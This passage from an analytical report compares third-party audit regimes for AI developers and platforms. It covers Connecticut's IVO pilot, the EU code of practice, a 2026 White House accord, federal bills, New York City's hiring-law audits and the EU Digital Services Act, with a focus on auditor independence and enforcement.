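Connecticut went further than Virginia by creating a pilot for IVOs in a broad AI law, which it enacted on 27 May 2026, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* reports. A later law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), replaced the section on the pilot and changed the dates. The pilot now runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department must run it "within available appropriations", which means the legislature promised no extra money.

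An applicant proposes which harms it will assess, what level of risk is acceptable for each, and how to measure whether a model stays within that level. It also submits its policies on independence and conflicts of interest. Under the original section, the department may approve up to five applicants and must sign an agreement with each that sets minimum auditing standards, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The legislature's analysis of the replacement describes its provisions as "substantially similar" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), so the replacement probably keeps these features.

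Developers join voluntarily. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO model, says verified companies gain "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. Under the original section, a company facing a private lawsuit over injury or property damage could show the court that an IVO had verified its model for the relevant risk. This was not a complete defence, and a jury could still decide the company had been careless. A company lost the benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. It could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

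These limits are sensible, but a developer still gains from passing and can choose among as many as five organisations, each of which has proposed its own definition of acceptable risk. Competition made New York's emissions testers more lenient even though they had a common standard. Connecticut's minimum standards will have to prevent competition from having the same effect on these organisations.

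The original section did give the state an unusual way to punish poor work. It could revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model caused a harm that the IVO was supposed to assess and the harm revealed a material weakness in the IVO's methods. In the flat-fee model, this raises L0, the loss from honestly missing a problem, which gives the IVO a reason to search. But searching pays for itself only if L0 exceeds $10m, and a place in a small pilot is unlikely to be worth that much.

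The University of Connecticut's policy institute will help evaluate the pilot. Its findings would be more informative if they included back-checks of some assessments.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk.

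Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models, in addition to testing by their own staff. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and failed to find one. While evaluators are scarce, some developers may really be unable to find one. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms, and still comply as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

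The code describes an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. Under the code, developers should also give available outside reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and let evaluators control the publication of their findings. This would give evaluators a right to publish, except that existing confidentiality agreements take precedence. An evaluator that signed terms like OpenAI's, which require the company's approval to publish, would gain little from it.

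The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger tool, the power to evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or suspects a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer can't choose or dismiss the experts, so this is close to a back-check by an outside evaluator. How much this power deters developers depends on how often the Commission uses it.

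### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release.
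2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord's fourth layer usefully gives the auditor a reporting line to the board, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". According to its text, some of the accord's measures might one day become law.

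The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

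The order of these steps is odd, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before the internal standards exist. The auditors could use that month to criticise weak drafts, but if they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work. Four weeks is also a short time to find and vet an auditor, so companies will probably turn to organisations they already know.

The White House's description of the auditor's job has also shifted. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies will hire one "to monitor model safety". An outsider who monitors models from day to day becomes part of the controls, so someone else should audit them. The statement may just be loosely worded, but the companies will have to specify in their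 contracts which job they are paying for.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might give extensive access to an evaluator with no other ties to the company, while the other might agree on a narrow scope with a consultancy that designed its controls and receive a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Accredited firms such as her own, Schellman, would benefit from these rules, but readers can see the omissions in the accord's text.

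The companies have agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, so they could fill this gap together. A single company could also fill it by publishing its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the fee and the terms on which either side can end the contract. Readers will learn more from those details than from an announcement that the company met the December deadline.

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills would rely more on government evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the latest proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards,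 so its evaluators would have fewer fixed criteria to apply.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. However, a future administration could tell the evaluators to be lenient. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which should make some developers more eager to learn of problems early. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

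Neither bill is law, and both will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Neither would override stronger state laws, so Illinois would still require its audits. Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own act only if that rule requires comparable independent audits, so a voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify.

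### Two older audit laws

Nobody yet knows how well the new AI laws will work. Two earlier laws with similar rules have led to audits of algorithms and online platforms.

| | New York City's hiring law | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly, for employers that use certain hiring tools | Yes, yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines |
| Who selects the auditor and pays? | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
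| Contingent fees | No specific ban | The auditor may not accept them |
| Financial ties | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or vendor | No conflicts of interest, and no related consulting for a year before or after |
| Later employment | Not during the audit | No specific rule |
| Who gets the report? | The employer or vendor, and the employer publishes a summary | The platform, which sends regulators the full text |
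| Who redacts it? | The employer publishes only a summary | The platform, in the public version |
| Who can penalise the auditor? | Nobody, under the law | Nobody, under the act |

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring audits of software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or forbid employers to use a tool with a low one, but relies on publicity to embarrass them.

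For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. It applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can conclude that it doesn't have to comply. It can also reach that conclusion after commissioning an audit and disliking the result, so the published audits may show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

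Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the same law. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. People also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors were playing. The city's rules on independence didn't give auditors access to data or require anyone to use an auditor.

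Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for it. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois avoids the hiring law's most obvious weakness, which is that companies can easily declare themselves exempt. A large AI developer will find that hard, because computing power and revenue are much easier to establish than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. Illinois also gives auditors a right of access. But the hiring law shows that such rules depend heavily on an enforcer that reads the reports and notices missing ones, and Illinois's enforcers will see only what developers choose not to redact.

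The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to the Illinois model. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet the act's rules, including duties to assess and reduce risks to society. An auditor must not have done related consulting for the platform in the previous year, must promise not to do any in the following year, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

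Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024, and several contained an overall negative opinion. An auditor has to give one if the platform fails even a single obligation, so a negative opinion can mean anything from one missed deadline to a serious breach. The platforms paid these auditors, who still reported failures, which suggests that developer-pays audits don't always find no problems. Nobody systematically repeated the auditors' work, so it is unclear how many failures they missed.

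The legal setting probably helped. A platform may remove confidential or sensitive material from the public version of its audit, but the Commission and a national regulator receive the full report and the reasons for each removal. An auditor that overlooks an obvious breach therefore risks being contradicted by a regulator that has the same report. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It also conducts its own investigations, and had opened a formal case against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared.

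Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had the most difficulty with vague duties. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it identifies, but there is no accepted standard for judging whether it has. Under the EU's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can question these benchmarks, but checking whether the platform met them is much easier than proving they were too low. An Illinois auditor will face the same temptation to accept the developer's own standards when it examines a framework the developer wrote.

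After a DSA audit that isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to explain what it will do about each of the auditor's recommendations or justify doing nothing. It later publishes this response with the audit. In Illinois, a developer whose auditor finds that it hasn't followed its own framework may face a penalty, but it doesn't have to tell the auditor, the state or the public how it will fix the problem.
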